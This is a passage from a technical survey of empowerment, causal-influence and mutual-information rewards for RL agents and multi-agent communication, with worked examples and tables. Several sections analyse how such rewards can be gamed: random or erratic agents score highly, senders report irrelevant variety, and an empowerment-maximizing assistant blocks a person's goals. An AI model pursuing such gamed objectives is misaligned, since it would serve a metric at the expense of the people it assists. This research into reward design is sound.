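Effective empowerment can also be a measurement instead of a reward. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses it to judge an agent's capability without writing tasks for it. The paper's method, EELMA, turns the text of states and actions into lists of numbers, then applies Myers and colleagues' comparison of predictions with and without the action. In two small games, its estimates closely matched values calculated by counting outcomes. When Song and colleagues described the same grid positions in varied English, EELMA's typical error was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 bits for counting, which treats every new wording as a new state.

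Agents that earned more task reward generally scored higher. Without chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason in writing before it acts, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. On simulated websites, the score's correlation with task reward was 0.83 to 0.94 in three of four settings. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship.

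These results don't show whether an agent acting at random would score high, because Song and colleagues' main comparisons include only agents trying to complete tasks. An agent stuck in a loop is both predictable and unsuccessful, so its low score is compatible with either answer.

The formula suggests that random agents can score high. Take an agent that walks along a line and flips a coin before each step to decide between left and right. The table gives the information that its current step carries about where it will be later:

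| Steps ahead | Random walker (bits) | Walker that always goes right (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.311 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0 |

Later coin flips gradually hide the effect of the current one. Looking further ahead therefore weakens the advantage of acting at random, but the walker with a fixed destination still scores zero.

Random text might do much worse than random steps, because most of it would have no effect on a website. Song and colleagues tested an agent that had to find a username and password, then log in to a shop's administration page. Typing valid login details scored 0.365 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.127. The true average for an action cannot be negative, so the second figure must include estimation or sampling error. Still, the gap fits the earlier result that the measure rewards variety only among actions with distinguishable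 effects, so an agent that clicked working links at random could score well.

### Whether a person could reach each possible goal

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that gives no credit for randomness. For each goal g that a person might have, they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried. This capability, C(s,g), is 1 if the current state already meets the goal. Otherwise it is the expected capability in the next state, slightly discounted for the delay, or zero if the interaction has ended. The person's power is

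power = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable success at one goal counts for more than an even chance at each of two. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2.

With labelled buttons, the person can reach each of the four doors with certainty. Ignoring the discount, the sum is 4 and the power is 2 bits. Without labels, each capability is ¼, the sum is ¼ and the power falls to −2 bits. The labels raise the power even if the person always wants the same door, because the sum includes every door. Heitzig and Potham normally include a goal that the current state already meets, which keeps the power from going negative.

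The behaviour behind a high score has low entropy. A person who knows how to reach a goal can do the same thing every time, and the variety in behaviour comes from considering different goals. Heitzig and Potham also allow for people who make random mistakes, but these reduce the chance of success and so lower the score.

In one example, a robot can ask for confirmation before it carries out an order. If the person makes a mistake on 10% of choices and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, the robot does best to ask once, which raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 89% to 96%. A robot that maximized channel capacity would gain nothing by asking.

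In another example, the robot decides how many options to offer. The person is more likely to pick the option they want than any other, by a factor of e^β, but long menus leave more room for mistakes. The best number of options is about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this gives 19 options, and the person would get the one they want only 53% of the time. For a fairly careful person, the success rate at the best menu size is roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ, regardless of β. A designer who wanted 90% would need a ζ of about 10. Unless the designer sets ζ high enough, the measure still favors a wide menu from which the person often picks the wrong option.

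### From reachable goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this measure to empowerment through a chain of inequalities:

B(s) ≤ I(G;ξ|s) ≤ I(A→ξ|s) ≤ empowerment.

G is the person's goal, and an observer initially considers every candidate goal equally likely. ξ is the sequence of states that follows. I(G;ξ|s), called goal revelation, is how much those states reveal about the goal. I(A→ξ|s) is the information that the person's actual actions pass to the states after them. B(s) is a lower bound on goal revelation, calculated from Heitzig and Potham's power measure. If a person can reliably reach different goals, an observer can often work out which goal they had from where they end up.

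The power measure itself can exceed empowerment. Only B(s), which rises with it, has to be smaller.

The two middle quantities differ by exactly the information that comes from randomness in the person's actions:

I(A→ξ|s) = I(G;ξ|s) + I(A→ξ|G,s).

The last term counts effects of the person's actions that their goal does not explain. It is zero for someone who pursues each goal in a fixed way, and it can be large for someone who acts erratically. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call maximizing the information from actions and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", because one requires randomness and the other tends to remove it. With the four doors equally likely as goals, the quantities in bits are:

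| Buttons | B(s) | Goal revelation | Information from actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No labels | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Every label wrong | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last row illustrates a failure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove in general. If the labels are consistently wrong, an observer can still infer from the open door which door the person wanted, but the person never gets it. In their example, an interface with two possible outcomes delivers the intended one 90% of the time. Swapping the outcomes leaves goal revelation at 0.9 bits but reduces the person's success to zero and B(s) from 0.531 bits to zero.

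Empowerment proper can also favour an unhelpful assistant, even without any randomness. In another example, a person has three steps and four possible goals. One assistant lets them reach any goal, which gives an empowerment of 3.70 bits. The other blocks every goal but lets them flip seven unrelated switches, which gives 9 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would act like the second one. A person who cared only about the goals would have no reason to flip the switches, so the mutual information computed from their actual actions could be zero.

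To see how often the measures disagree in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both goal revelation and B(s) in 41.8%. These environments had no irrelevant switches or wrong labels, and the simulated people pursued their goals without randomness, so the measures could disagree more in real settings.

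Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids both failures when the robot has the right list of goals and an accurate model of how people pursue them. They have so far analysed it only in small theoretical examples, and they warn that a robot's model could become wishful thinking. In the door example, a robot that wrongly believed the person had memorized the buttons would calculate a power of 2 bits with or without labels, so it would have no reason to add them.

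## Fixing the action distribution used for comparison

A steady influencer scores zero on mutual information because the reference response is computed from its own policy. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by replacing mutual information with a different measure. A smaller change is to keep the same divergences but have the designer choose the actions used to compute the reference response, either as a fixed distribution over all actions or as a single default action.

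### Intervening on an action

Causal theory seems a natural place to look for such a fix, because it distinguishes seeing someone act from setting the action from outside. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare the problem to tracing a river with dye. One could inject random noise at one point of a system and see where it turns up. But information doesn't add up as water does, so the noise would measure the flow in a disturbed system, and they wanted the flow in the undisturbed one. They define it as

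I(A→B) = Σ p(a) D[ p(b|do(a)) ‖ Σ p(a′) p(b|do(a′)) ],

where the sums run over actions and do(a) means that someone sets the action to a, whatever would otherwise have caused it.

This gives the right answer for the two drivers at a red light. Pressing one driver's brake by hand has no effect on the other driver, so the flow is zero, even though their actions share 1 bit. Intervening removes the confounding but not the gain from randomizing, because the weights p(a) are still the frequencies with which the agent takes each action. The steady driver still scores zero, and the coin-flipping influencer in the copying game still scores highest.

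In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) reach a similar result by another route. They treat the influence of X on Y as a communication line, cut it, and feed the receiving end an independent copy of X drawn from X's actual distribution. The causal strength is the divergence of the original system from the cut one. When X is the only cause of Y, they require this strength to equal the mutual information between X and Y. They also considered channel capacity, which they describe as potential rather than factual influence, but preferred mutual information, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. Their measure therefore gives the steady driver zero influence by design.

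Causal strength does help an influencer whose actions vary with the situation. Suppose that in the copying game both players see a light that is red half the time, and the influencer goes left on red and right on green. Given the light, its move is certain, so the conditional mutual information is zero. Cutting the line replaces the move with one that is independent of the light, so the reference response is half left and half right, and the causal strength is 0.531 bits. This advantage disappears when the action doesn't depend on the situation. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that for independent causes, causal strength equals the conditional mutual information given the other causes, so an influencer that always goes left still scores zero.

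A reward also needs a value for each moment, but causal strength is an average. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) points out that causal strength doesn't represent how influence differs from one realization to another.

### A score for the situation

*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) supplies such a value and also replaces the agent's own action distribution. The researchers start from a robot arm at a table, which can move an object only when it is close enough to touch it. A learning robot is rarely that close, and they wanted to detect the moments when it is so that the robot could learn more from them.

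The causal graph for one time step has a node for the current state of each entity (the arm and the object, for example), one for the action, and one for each entity's next state. Arrows run from every current state and from the action to every next state, because any of these interactions might occur at some point. In a particular situation s, most of them don't occur. Deleting their arrows leaves a local graph, and the question is whether it still has an arrow from the action to the object's next state.

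Seitzer and colleagues say that the agent is in control of the object in s if that arrow is present under every policy that gives each action some probability. Checking every policy would be impossible, but they prove that one is enough:

- Suppose that under some policy the object's next state depends on the action. Then two actions, both with positive probability, lead to different distributions over next states. Any policy that uses every action uses these two, so the dependence appears there as well.
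- Suppose that under a policy that uses every action there is no dependence. Then all actions lead to the same distribution over next states, and no policy can create a dependence.

The proof assumes that the response to each action stays the same when the policy changes. It also shows why a policy that omits actions is not enough. An influencer that always turns left produces no dependence, even though a right turn would have revealed one.

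Since any such policy will do, Seitzer and colleagues choose the uniform one. They call the resulting score causal action influence:

C(s) = average over uniformly chosen a of D[ p(s′|s,a) ‖ p̄(s′|s) ],

where s′ is the object's next state and p̄ is the average of its distributions over all actions, equally weighted. Averaged over situations, C(s) equals the causal strength for an agent that chooses its actions without regard to the situation.

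The proof justifies using the uniform policy only to decide whether there is any influence. In the copying game, the score is positive both for going left 99% of the time (0.025 bits) and for going left half the time (0.531 bits). The size of C(s) is therefore partly a convention. It can't exceed one-step empowerment, and in the traffic example it comes close, at 0.311 bits against 0.322.

C(s) depends only on the situation s, so when Seitzer and colleagues use it as a reward, the agent receives the same amount in s whatever it does there. It can gain only by reaching situations where its actions would matter. In the two-turn copying game, each turn now gives a reward of 0.531 bits if the responder is present, however the influencer moves. The best policy therefore always moves left first, whereas under the own-policy reward it does so about 64% of the time.

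To estimate C(s), Seitzer and colleagues train a neural network to predict a bell curve for the object's next position, given the situation and the action. They then sample 64 actions uniformly (32 while training the robot), run the network once for each, and average the predictions to get the reference. The estimate is the average divergence of the predictions from this reference. Each prediction makes up one sixty-fourth of the reference, so apart from approximation error, no estimate can exceed log₂ 64, or 6 bits.

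### The robot arm

Seitzer and colleagues first checked whether the score identifies situations where the agent has influence. They tested it in a simple game where the agent slides an object by hitting it, and on a simulated arm that picks up objects. In the table, ranking is the chance that a situation with influence scores higher than one without, so guessing would give 0.5. Average precision falls when false alarms are common.

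| Score | Sliding: ranking | Sliding: precision | Arm: ranking | Arm: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Uncertainty about the object | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Attention weights of a Transformer | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Actual contact | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Contact does worse because it misses cases where the arm had influence because it could have touched the object, but moved away. The true labels for the arm are approximate, since Seitzer and colleagues derived them from how far the arm could move in one step.

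They then trained the arm with C(s) as its only reward. After 2,000 episodes it had learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air, where most of the gripper's possible actions would move the object. An own-policy score would not reward holding something still. The learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, trains a policy that picks a single action in each situation and adds noise only for exploration, so without that noise an own-policy mutual information would always have been zero. The result isn't a clean test of steadiness, though, because the algorithm's settings also included a penalty for large actions, which discourages shaking by itself.

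Adding C(s) to the task reward as a bonus let the arm reach a 60% success rate about four times faster than the same algorithm without it. Replaying episodes more often when they had more influence made learning 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than a standard method of choosing episodes. When Seitzer and colleagues combined these changes with a third, described below, the arm succeeded 95% of the time after 3,000 episodes.

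### Scoring each action against a fixed reference

The third change is to score actions instead of situations. When the arm would otherwise explore at random, it samples several actions and takes the one whose predicted effect diverges most from the average. This roughly doubled the speed of learning. Such a score would have a different effect from C(s) if it were used as a reward.

Let q₀ be any reference response that the influencer's policy does not determine. Action a earns D₀(a), the divergence of the responder's reaction r(·|a) from q₀, and the expected reward is

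J(π) = Σ π(a) D₀(a).

With the response rule fixed, no D₀(a) depends on the policy, so J is linear in π. J(π) is a weighted average of the D₀(a), so it can't exceed the largest of them. The influencer reaches that maximum by always taking the corresponding action, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. A random policy can do equally well only by mixing actions that tie for the largest D₀(a). Under the own-policy reference, the D(a) change with π, which made the score concave and could favour mixing.

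Over many steps, a fixed reference distribution turns influence into an ordinary reward that depends on the situation and the action. If the influencer can see the whole situation and the responder's rule stays fixed, a standard theorem for finite Markov decision processes again guarantees an optimal deterministic policy. The guarantee fails if the responder is learning to predict the influencer, since randomness can then help for other reasons, as in rock-paper-scissors.

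The fixed-reference score also contains the old one. Multiplying and dividing by the policy's own average response q inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = I(A;B) + D(q‖q₀).

The second term measures how far the influencer has shifted the responder's average behaviour from the reference. It rewards an influencer for making the responder go left 90% of the time, which mutual information does not. In the copying game with a uniform reference q₀ (half left, half right), the mutual information at p = 90% is 0.211 bits and the second term is 0.320 bits. At p = 100%, they are 0 and 0.531 bits. The sum is the same at every p because the influencer scores 0.531 bits whether it goes left or right.

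If the designer instead makes "left" the default action, q₀ is the responder's usual reaction to a left turn. A left turn then earns nothing, and a right turn earns 2.536 bits. An always-left influencer would earn the same amount for its first right turn under the own-policy reference.

| Influencer goes left (p) | Own-policy reference | Uniform reference | Default action: left |
|---|---|---|---|
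| 100% | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.211 | 0.531 | 0.254 |
| 50% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1.268 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.531 | 2.536 |

An influencer with this reward goes right every time. The default action has replaced erratic behaviour with constant deviation from the default.

Constant deviation can hurt task performance more. In the earlier example with 1 point for each left turn, the influencer starts to move away from left at the same influence weight, β = 0.394, under both references. At β = 0.5, it still earns 0.937 points per turn under the own-policy reward, but with left as the default, it goes right on every turn and earns no points.

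A uniform reference doesn't prevent this either, unless all actions earn the same. In traffic, a swerve earns 0.415 bits against the uniform reference and steady driving earns 0.208, so a driver rewarded for each action would always swerve. A driver rewarded with C(s) would get 0.311 bits either way. If the reference is a single default action, a swerve earns 1 bit when the default is steady driving, but steady driving earns an infinite reward when the default is swerving. This is because the follower sometimes doesn't brake after steady driving, and the reference gives that zero probability. A uniform reference over K actions limits each reward to log₂ K, because it includes every action's response with weight 1/K.

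### Imagined and recorded actions among several agents

Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the situation score to agents that influence one another. They argue that a robot close to another and in its path strongly influences the other robot, whatever the first robot does next. Each agent's reward is the team's task reward plus a term, weighted by α, for the influence its actions could have on every other agent's next state.

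The uniformly chosen actions are only hypothetical. A network learns from past behaviour to predict one agent's next state from another agent's state and action. The program approximates the average outcome with 64 samples, and a second network estimates the mutual information by learning to tell matching pairs of actions and outcomes from mismatched ones.

Imagining an action in a learned model is a weaker intervention than taking it. The prediction network receives the acting agent's state and action, and its training data come from agents all pursuing the same task. If two predators tend to turn towards the same prey, one predator's turn helps predict where the other will go, even if neither reacts to the other. The network could learn this correlation, which would then be counted as influence, and sampling actions uniformly after training wouldn't correct the error.

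Du and colleagues tested the method with three to five agents on catching prey, covering landmarks and spacing themselves along a line. It earned more reward than the algorithm it builds on and than Jaques and colleagues' social influence method. Its lead was small with four predators, and on the line task with three agents it only matched PMIC, another method based on mutual information. Among the five weights tested, performance peaked at α = 0.01.

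In a task with five predators, Du and colleagues replaced the fixed uniform distribution with actions drawn from the replay buffer, the stored record of what the agents had done, and performance dropped substantially. The replay buffer follows the policy with a delay, so an agent could raise its later scores by varying its actions now. The drop is consistent with that incentive, but Du and colleagues attribute it to poorer estimates of influence, and they don't report how random the agents' actions were in either version.

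In *Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2025) have the agents actually take the random actions, before training begins. For one agent at a time, they fix its teammates' actions for an episode while the agent itself acts at random. They then calculate the mutual information between whether the agent took a particular action and how each environment variable changed. If it exceeds 0.3, the variable belongs to that action's influence scope. For instance, the scope of walking would include the agent's own position, and the scope of pressing a button would include the button's state. They used 10,000 recorded steps for a battle with eight agents and 2,000 for each of the other tasks.

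Han and colleagues use the scopes to decide which agent deserves credit when the team makes progress towards a goal, and to limit each agent's exploration to variables it can affect, but they don't reward influence itself. The program finishes measuring influence before the policy starts to learn, so an agent can't raise its reward by making itself look more influential. In a StarCraft battle of two units against one, where the only rewards were for winning or losing, the method did 56% better than the strongest alternative after 1.6 million steps. Without the influence scopes, it failed to learn. However, the scopes describe an action's average effect during random play, so they may omit effects that occur only in situations random play rarely reaches.

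### Actions the influencer never takes

Using a fixed reference requires knowing how the responder would react to every action in it. As Janzing and colleagues point out, observation alone can't reveal this for combinations that never occur, even to someone who has the correct causal graph. Suppose an influencer in the copying game has only ever gone left. The uniform score is zero if its model predicts the same response to a right turn, and 0.147 bits if the model predicts a coin flip. The true value is 0.531 bits.

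Errors in the other direction could be worse. An agent rewarded with C(s) might settle in a situation where its model greatly overestimates what some untried action would do, and then never try that action and so never correct the mistake. This failure is not reported in any of these experiments, but Seitzer and colleagues warn that the model needs training data that include the actions it will evaluate. Their robot started with 200 episodes of random behaviour and afterwards explored on 30% of its steps. Some randomness is therefore still necessary, but the designer sets the amount, and the agent gets no extra reward for adding to it. Even with this data, the score registered no influence when the arm hovered near the object after a brief touch, although the arm could probably have reached it.

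The results also depend on how the designer lists the actions. Listing ten versions of left in the copying game would lower C(s) from 0.531 to 0.195 bits without changing what the influencer can bring about. With only two versions of left, the short and long steps from the earlier example, C(s) is 0.479 bits. If each action is scored separately, each left step then earns 0.269 bits and a right step earns 0.900, so an influencer that was previously indifferent would always go right. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the designer must likewise choose the range and scale on which the distribution is uniform.

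Han and colleagues' threshold has a related problem. Their score compares taking one action with taking any other, so it can't exceed the entropy of that yes-or-no variable. For an agent choosing evenly among nine actions, this limit is 0.50 bits, and among 14 it is 0.37 bits. With 20 actions it would be 0.29 bits, so no action could pass a threshold of 0.3, however large its effect.

A uniform distribution also gives absurd actions the same weight as sensible ones. A car next to a cyclist would have a high C(s), because the possible actions include steering into the cyclist. Rewarding a driver for C(s) wouldn't encourage swerving, but it would encourage staying close to cyclists. The designer could instead use a distribution of plausible actions, such as one taken from recordings of human drivers. The linearity proof still holds for any such distribution, as long as the designer doesn't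 keep updating it to match the influencer's behaviour.

### Assuming that all actions are equally common

In InfoPG, the method Konan, Seraj and Gombolay (2022) present in *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming*, agents exchange provisional actions and revise them in response to their neighbours before acting. Konan and colleagues argue that training these agents on task rewards also increases the mutual information between their actions. Their proof assumes that each agent, averaged over what its neighbours do, takes every action equally often. This fixes the entropy of its actions at log₂ of the number of actions, so the mutual information can rise only if the agent responds more predictably to its neighbours.

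If agents used all actions equally, randomizing would gain them nothing. But training doesn't make them do so, and assuming that they do can give a high score to an agent that has no influence. Konan and colleagues estimate mutual information as the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound. For an agent with two actions that always goes left, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 2 bits, so the estimate is 1 bit, the maximum possible with two actions, even though the true value is zero. The estimates rose during training as the teams improved, but they would also have risen if the agents had only become more certain of their actions.

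The rewards don't depend on that estimate. In Pistonball, where a row of pistons moves a ball, InfoPG earned 7.47 on average, compared with 4.10 for the learned-model version of Jaques and colleagues' influence reward. Konan and colleagues then made the middle piston move at random throughout training. Both methods learned much less well, which suggests that an erratic agent can harm neighbours trained to coordinate with it. A variant of InfoPG that weakens responses leading to worse results than expected was the most robust of the three.

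## Influence through messages

An erratic piston disrupts the ball's movement and loses its team task reward, but a message has no physical effect. If left and right in the copying game were only symbols, and the responder's moves didn't affect the influencer's points, the influencer would lose nothing by choosing left or right at random. Any positive influence weight would then make a coin flip the best policy.

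Economists call such messages cheap talk. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, list its three properties: sending a message doesn't in itself reduce the sender's payoff, the message doesn't commit the sender to any action, and nothing guarantees that it is true.

Only the receiver's response then limits the reward, since every sender scores zero if the receiver ignores all messages. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which two agents negotiated over how to divide a set of objects, sending a free message and a proposed division each turn. Agents trained on their own reward coordinated only through the proposals, while agents trained on their joint reward also learned to use the messages. A self-interested receiver may therefore ignore messages from noisy and honest senders alike, leaving both without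 a reward.

### Messages that nobody uses

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that at least one message changes the receiver's behaviour compared with a blank message.

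Lowe and colleagues tested both in simple games. In each round, two agents saw a table of payoffs for each of them, took turns sending one symbol, and then acted simultaneously. The agents had two, four or eight actions, and four, six or ten symbols. When the payoffs never changed, the agents didn't learn to communicate. When the payoffs were redrawn every round, the messages began to predict the sender's next action, as measured by speaker consistency, which Jaques and colleagues had also used in their message experiment.

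Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before anyone received it. The table gives speaker consistency in bits:

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Random symbols delivered instead | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Message layer left untrained | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

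In the second row, no message could have influenced anyone, yet the messages predicted the sender's actions about as well as before, and the agents earned about the same reward. The correlation came from the network's design. Messages and actions shared most of its layers, which learned to sort the payoffs by which action to take, so even an untrained message layer tended to produce different symbols for different actions.

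The receivers had little reason to use the messages. A network trained to predict an agent's action from the payoffs did about as well without the agent's message as with it.

This result weakens speaker consistency as evidence of useful communication in Cleanup, but it doesn't account for the influence agents' higher scores there. Jaques and colleagues' ablated agents had the same network design and still scored lower.

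### Changing the message and watching the receiver

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take one round and hold fixed everything the receiver sees except the message.
2. Substitute each possible message in turn and record the receiver's action probabilities.
3. Weight each message by the probability that the sender would send it in that round, and calculate the mutual information between message and action.
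4. Average the result over many rounds.

The second step detects messages that have no effect, because they leave the receiver's probabilities unchanged. The third step uses the sender's own policy, so the measure depends on entropy in the same way as the influence reward.

Suppose that what the sender sees determines whether it will go left or right, and that it does each half the time. The receiver either ignores the sender's message or copies it 90% of the time:

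| Message | Receiver | Speaker consistency (bits) | Causal influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's true next move | Ignores it | 1 | 0 |
| Sender's true next move | Copies it | 1 | 0 |
| Coin flip | Copies it | 0 | 0.531 |
| Always "left" | Copies it | 0 | 0 |

The truthful sender scores zero even when the receiver follows it, because its message is certain in any given round. The constant sender, like the always-left influencer, scores zero because its behavior never varies.

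Lowe and colleagues introduced the measure because a simpler one that pools all rounds misses influence on receivers whose reaction to a message depends on the payoffs. In their example, the sender always truthfully announces its next action and the receiver chooses the best reply. But their own algorithm also gives zero if the payoffs determine the sender's action.

Lowe and colleagues regard causal influence as a necessary sign of listening. The copying receiver is a counterexample if it would behave differently after a blank message. It would then be listening by their definition, even though the constant sender's influence score is zero. Their definition compares a message with a fixed reference, the blank message, whereas the algorithm compares it with the sender's usual messages.

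Their published values may come from a different calculation than the printed algorithm. In 89% of test games with two actions, and in almost all games with eight, the value was within 2% of its minimum, which they interpret as no effect. This minimum is the logarithm of the number of symbols, but the formula implies a minimum of zero. Weighting all symbols equally and making a small normalization error would produce exactly that constant. If this is what happened, the sender's entropy did not affect the measurements, and the finding that receivers mostly ignored the messages is more secure than it would be under the printed algorithm.

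Turning off the messages after training is a less reliable test. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so performance can drop even if the messages never contained anything useful.

### Making variety depend on what the sender sees

*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) turns signalling and listening into training objectives. These are meant to help agents escape a common trap, in which the sender produces random symbols and the receiver ignores them. Slightly better messages may not be enough to escape it. If a trip to the apple patch is worthwhile only when the chance of an apple exceeds 20%, a message that raises the receiver's estimate from 5% to 6% gives the receiver no reason to react and the sender no reason to improve. An ordinary entropy bonus on messages makes the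 problem worse.

The first objective concerns the sender. If m is its message and x is everything it has seen and done so far, the information that the message carries about x is

I(m;x) = H(m) − H(m|x).

An influence reward that conditions on the sender's situation x can't exceed H(m|x), the randomness left in the message m once x is known. Here that randomness lowers the score, so the variety measured by H(m) has to come from sending different messages in different situations.

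Eccles and colleagues found that maximizing this quantity directly led to poor solutions. They suggest this is because the gradient becomes infinite as the messages become certain, and because a sender can't gradually change its code while its messages stay nearly certain. To gradually switch the symbol for "apple" from A to B, it must at some point be equally likely to send either, which requires at least 1 bit of entropy.

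They therefore maximize

λH(m) − (H(m|x) − T)²,

where T is a target for the remaining randomness and λ sets the balance between the two terms. They typically set T to about half the maximum entropy. The program calculates H(m|x) from the sender's network at each step and estimates H(m) from its average message probabilities over a batch of recent experience.

A sender with two symbols illustrates the effect. It sees an apple half the time, and λ is 1:

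| Sender | H(m) | H(m\|x) | Score with T = 0 | Score with T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Truthful 89% of the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Plain message entropy, H(m), gives the first three senders the same score. With a target of zero, the pair of terms favours the truthful sender, as intended. With a target of half the maximum, the truthful and random senders tie because each misses the target by the same amount. The best sender is then mostly truthful with some noise, and its messages carry 0.5 bits about the apple. This target limits randomness but still allows some, so a designer who wants reliable messages would have to lower the target later or rely on the task reward.

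The second objective rewards the receiver when its action probabilities differ greatly from those predicted by a copy of its network. The copy learns to predict the receiver's actions with all messages blanked out, so the difference reflects earlier messages as well as the latest one. The term rewards any reaction, including a reaction to noise, so it is safer to combine with the first objective than with an influence reward. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most ways of reacting to messages hurt performance. They gave the term a small weight because they wanted it only to get communication started.

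### Adding digits and finding treasure

In the first experiment, each of two agents saw a different handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to give the sum of the digits. Both earned 1 point for a correct answer. Without communication, the listener can be right only a tenth of the time. Eccles and colleagues ran each method 50 times and counted a run as good if the average reward ended above 0.2:

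| Extra objective | Good runs | Final reward in good runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Social influence reward | 0% | – |
| Listening | 88% | 0.92 |
| Signalling | 98% | 0.99 |
| Both | 100% | 0.98 |

The order of events during training supports their explanation. The listener's potential gain from using the messages rose first with the signalling objective, while the speaker's potential gain from sending better ones rose first with the listening objective. Each objective therefore gave the other agent something to learn from.

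The influence reward failed at every weight Eccles and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 10. They point out that for a fixed listener, the speaker's most influential policy does not depend on the digit it sees. A speaker that picks symbols at random can therefore score at least as well as one that uses a symbol for each digit.

This argument is consistent with the copying game, but the experiment doesn't show an influence reward producing erratic messages. The speaker seems never to have gained any influence over the listener, in which case its reward would have stayed near zero whatever it sent. The result is better evidence that an influence reward may fail to start communication than that it corrupts existing communication.

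The second experiment, Treasure Hunt, took place in a set of tunnels. One agent could find the treasure easily but never reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search. The finder sent one of five symbols at each step. Good runs here are those that beat the best of 50 runs without communication:

| Extra objective | Good runs | Final reward, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 12.45 |
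| Listening | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 94% | 15.14 |

The social influence reward again brought no significant improvement over ordinary communication. The two objectives solved only part of the problem. In a typical successful run, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there, leaving its partner to search the other tunnels.

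To check that the partner was listening, Eccles and colleagues replaced the finder's messages with a single repeated symbol, the one most closely associated with a particular tunnel. Unlike a blank, this symbol was already familiar to the partner. In the typical run, the partner reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the finder chose its own messages. In the run with the highest reward, the time fell from 85 steps to 41. Because the messages never varied during this test, an influence score based on them would have been zero, even though they more than halved the partner's travel time.

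### Reporting something irrelevant

The signalling objective requires the variety in messages to come from what the sender has seen, whether or not the receiver needs to know it. Suppose the sender can see an apple patch, which contains an apple in 5% of steps, and a lamp that flickers on and off at random. With two symbols and a target of zero, a sender that truthfully reports apples scores 0.286, while one that truthfully reports the lamp scores 1. The lamp report is useless to the receiver but scores higher because the lamp is less predictable. Similarly, one version of Belikov's reward gave a robot credit for waving according to randomly dealt cards.

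Eccles and colleagues recognize that much of what an agent sees doesn't help with the task and that a limited channel can't carry all of it. They rely on the task reward to select the useful part once communication has begun. This worked with the digits, where the speaker saw only what the listener needed. In Treasure Hunt, the finder also saw its own surroundings, and agents with the signalling objective alone still succeeded in 84% of runs. Neither test included a deliberate distraction like the lamp.

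The sender could also generate irrelevant variety itself. Since x includes its past actions, it could move left or right at random and then report the move it had just made. x would determine the message, but messages would still vary overall, so this would score as highly as reporting on the lamp. Eccles and colleagues use the objective as a loss that adjusts the message probabilities directly, which gives the sender no direct incentive to choose random moves. If a designer instead used the objective as a reward for the agent's whole behaviour, the agent would have a reason to move erratically.

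Even useful messages may not mean what they seem to mean. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that learned to identify pictures to each other by sending symbols. When Bouchacourt and Baroni tested these agents on patches of random visual noise, the agents communicated almost as well as they had about pictures. They were probably using the symbols to compare simple visual properties, such as brightness, and not to name the objects shown. This was enough for the receiver to choose correctly, so the task reward gave the agents no reason to develop anything closer to words.

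Both objectives also assume that the agents share a goal. Eccles and colleagues tested only fully cooperative games, and they warn that informative messages and responsive listening can make an agent easier to exploit when goals differ.

### Recent practice

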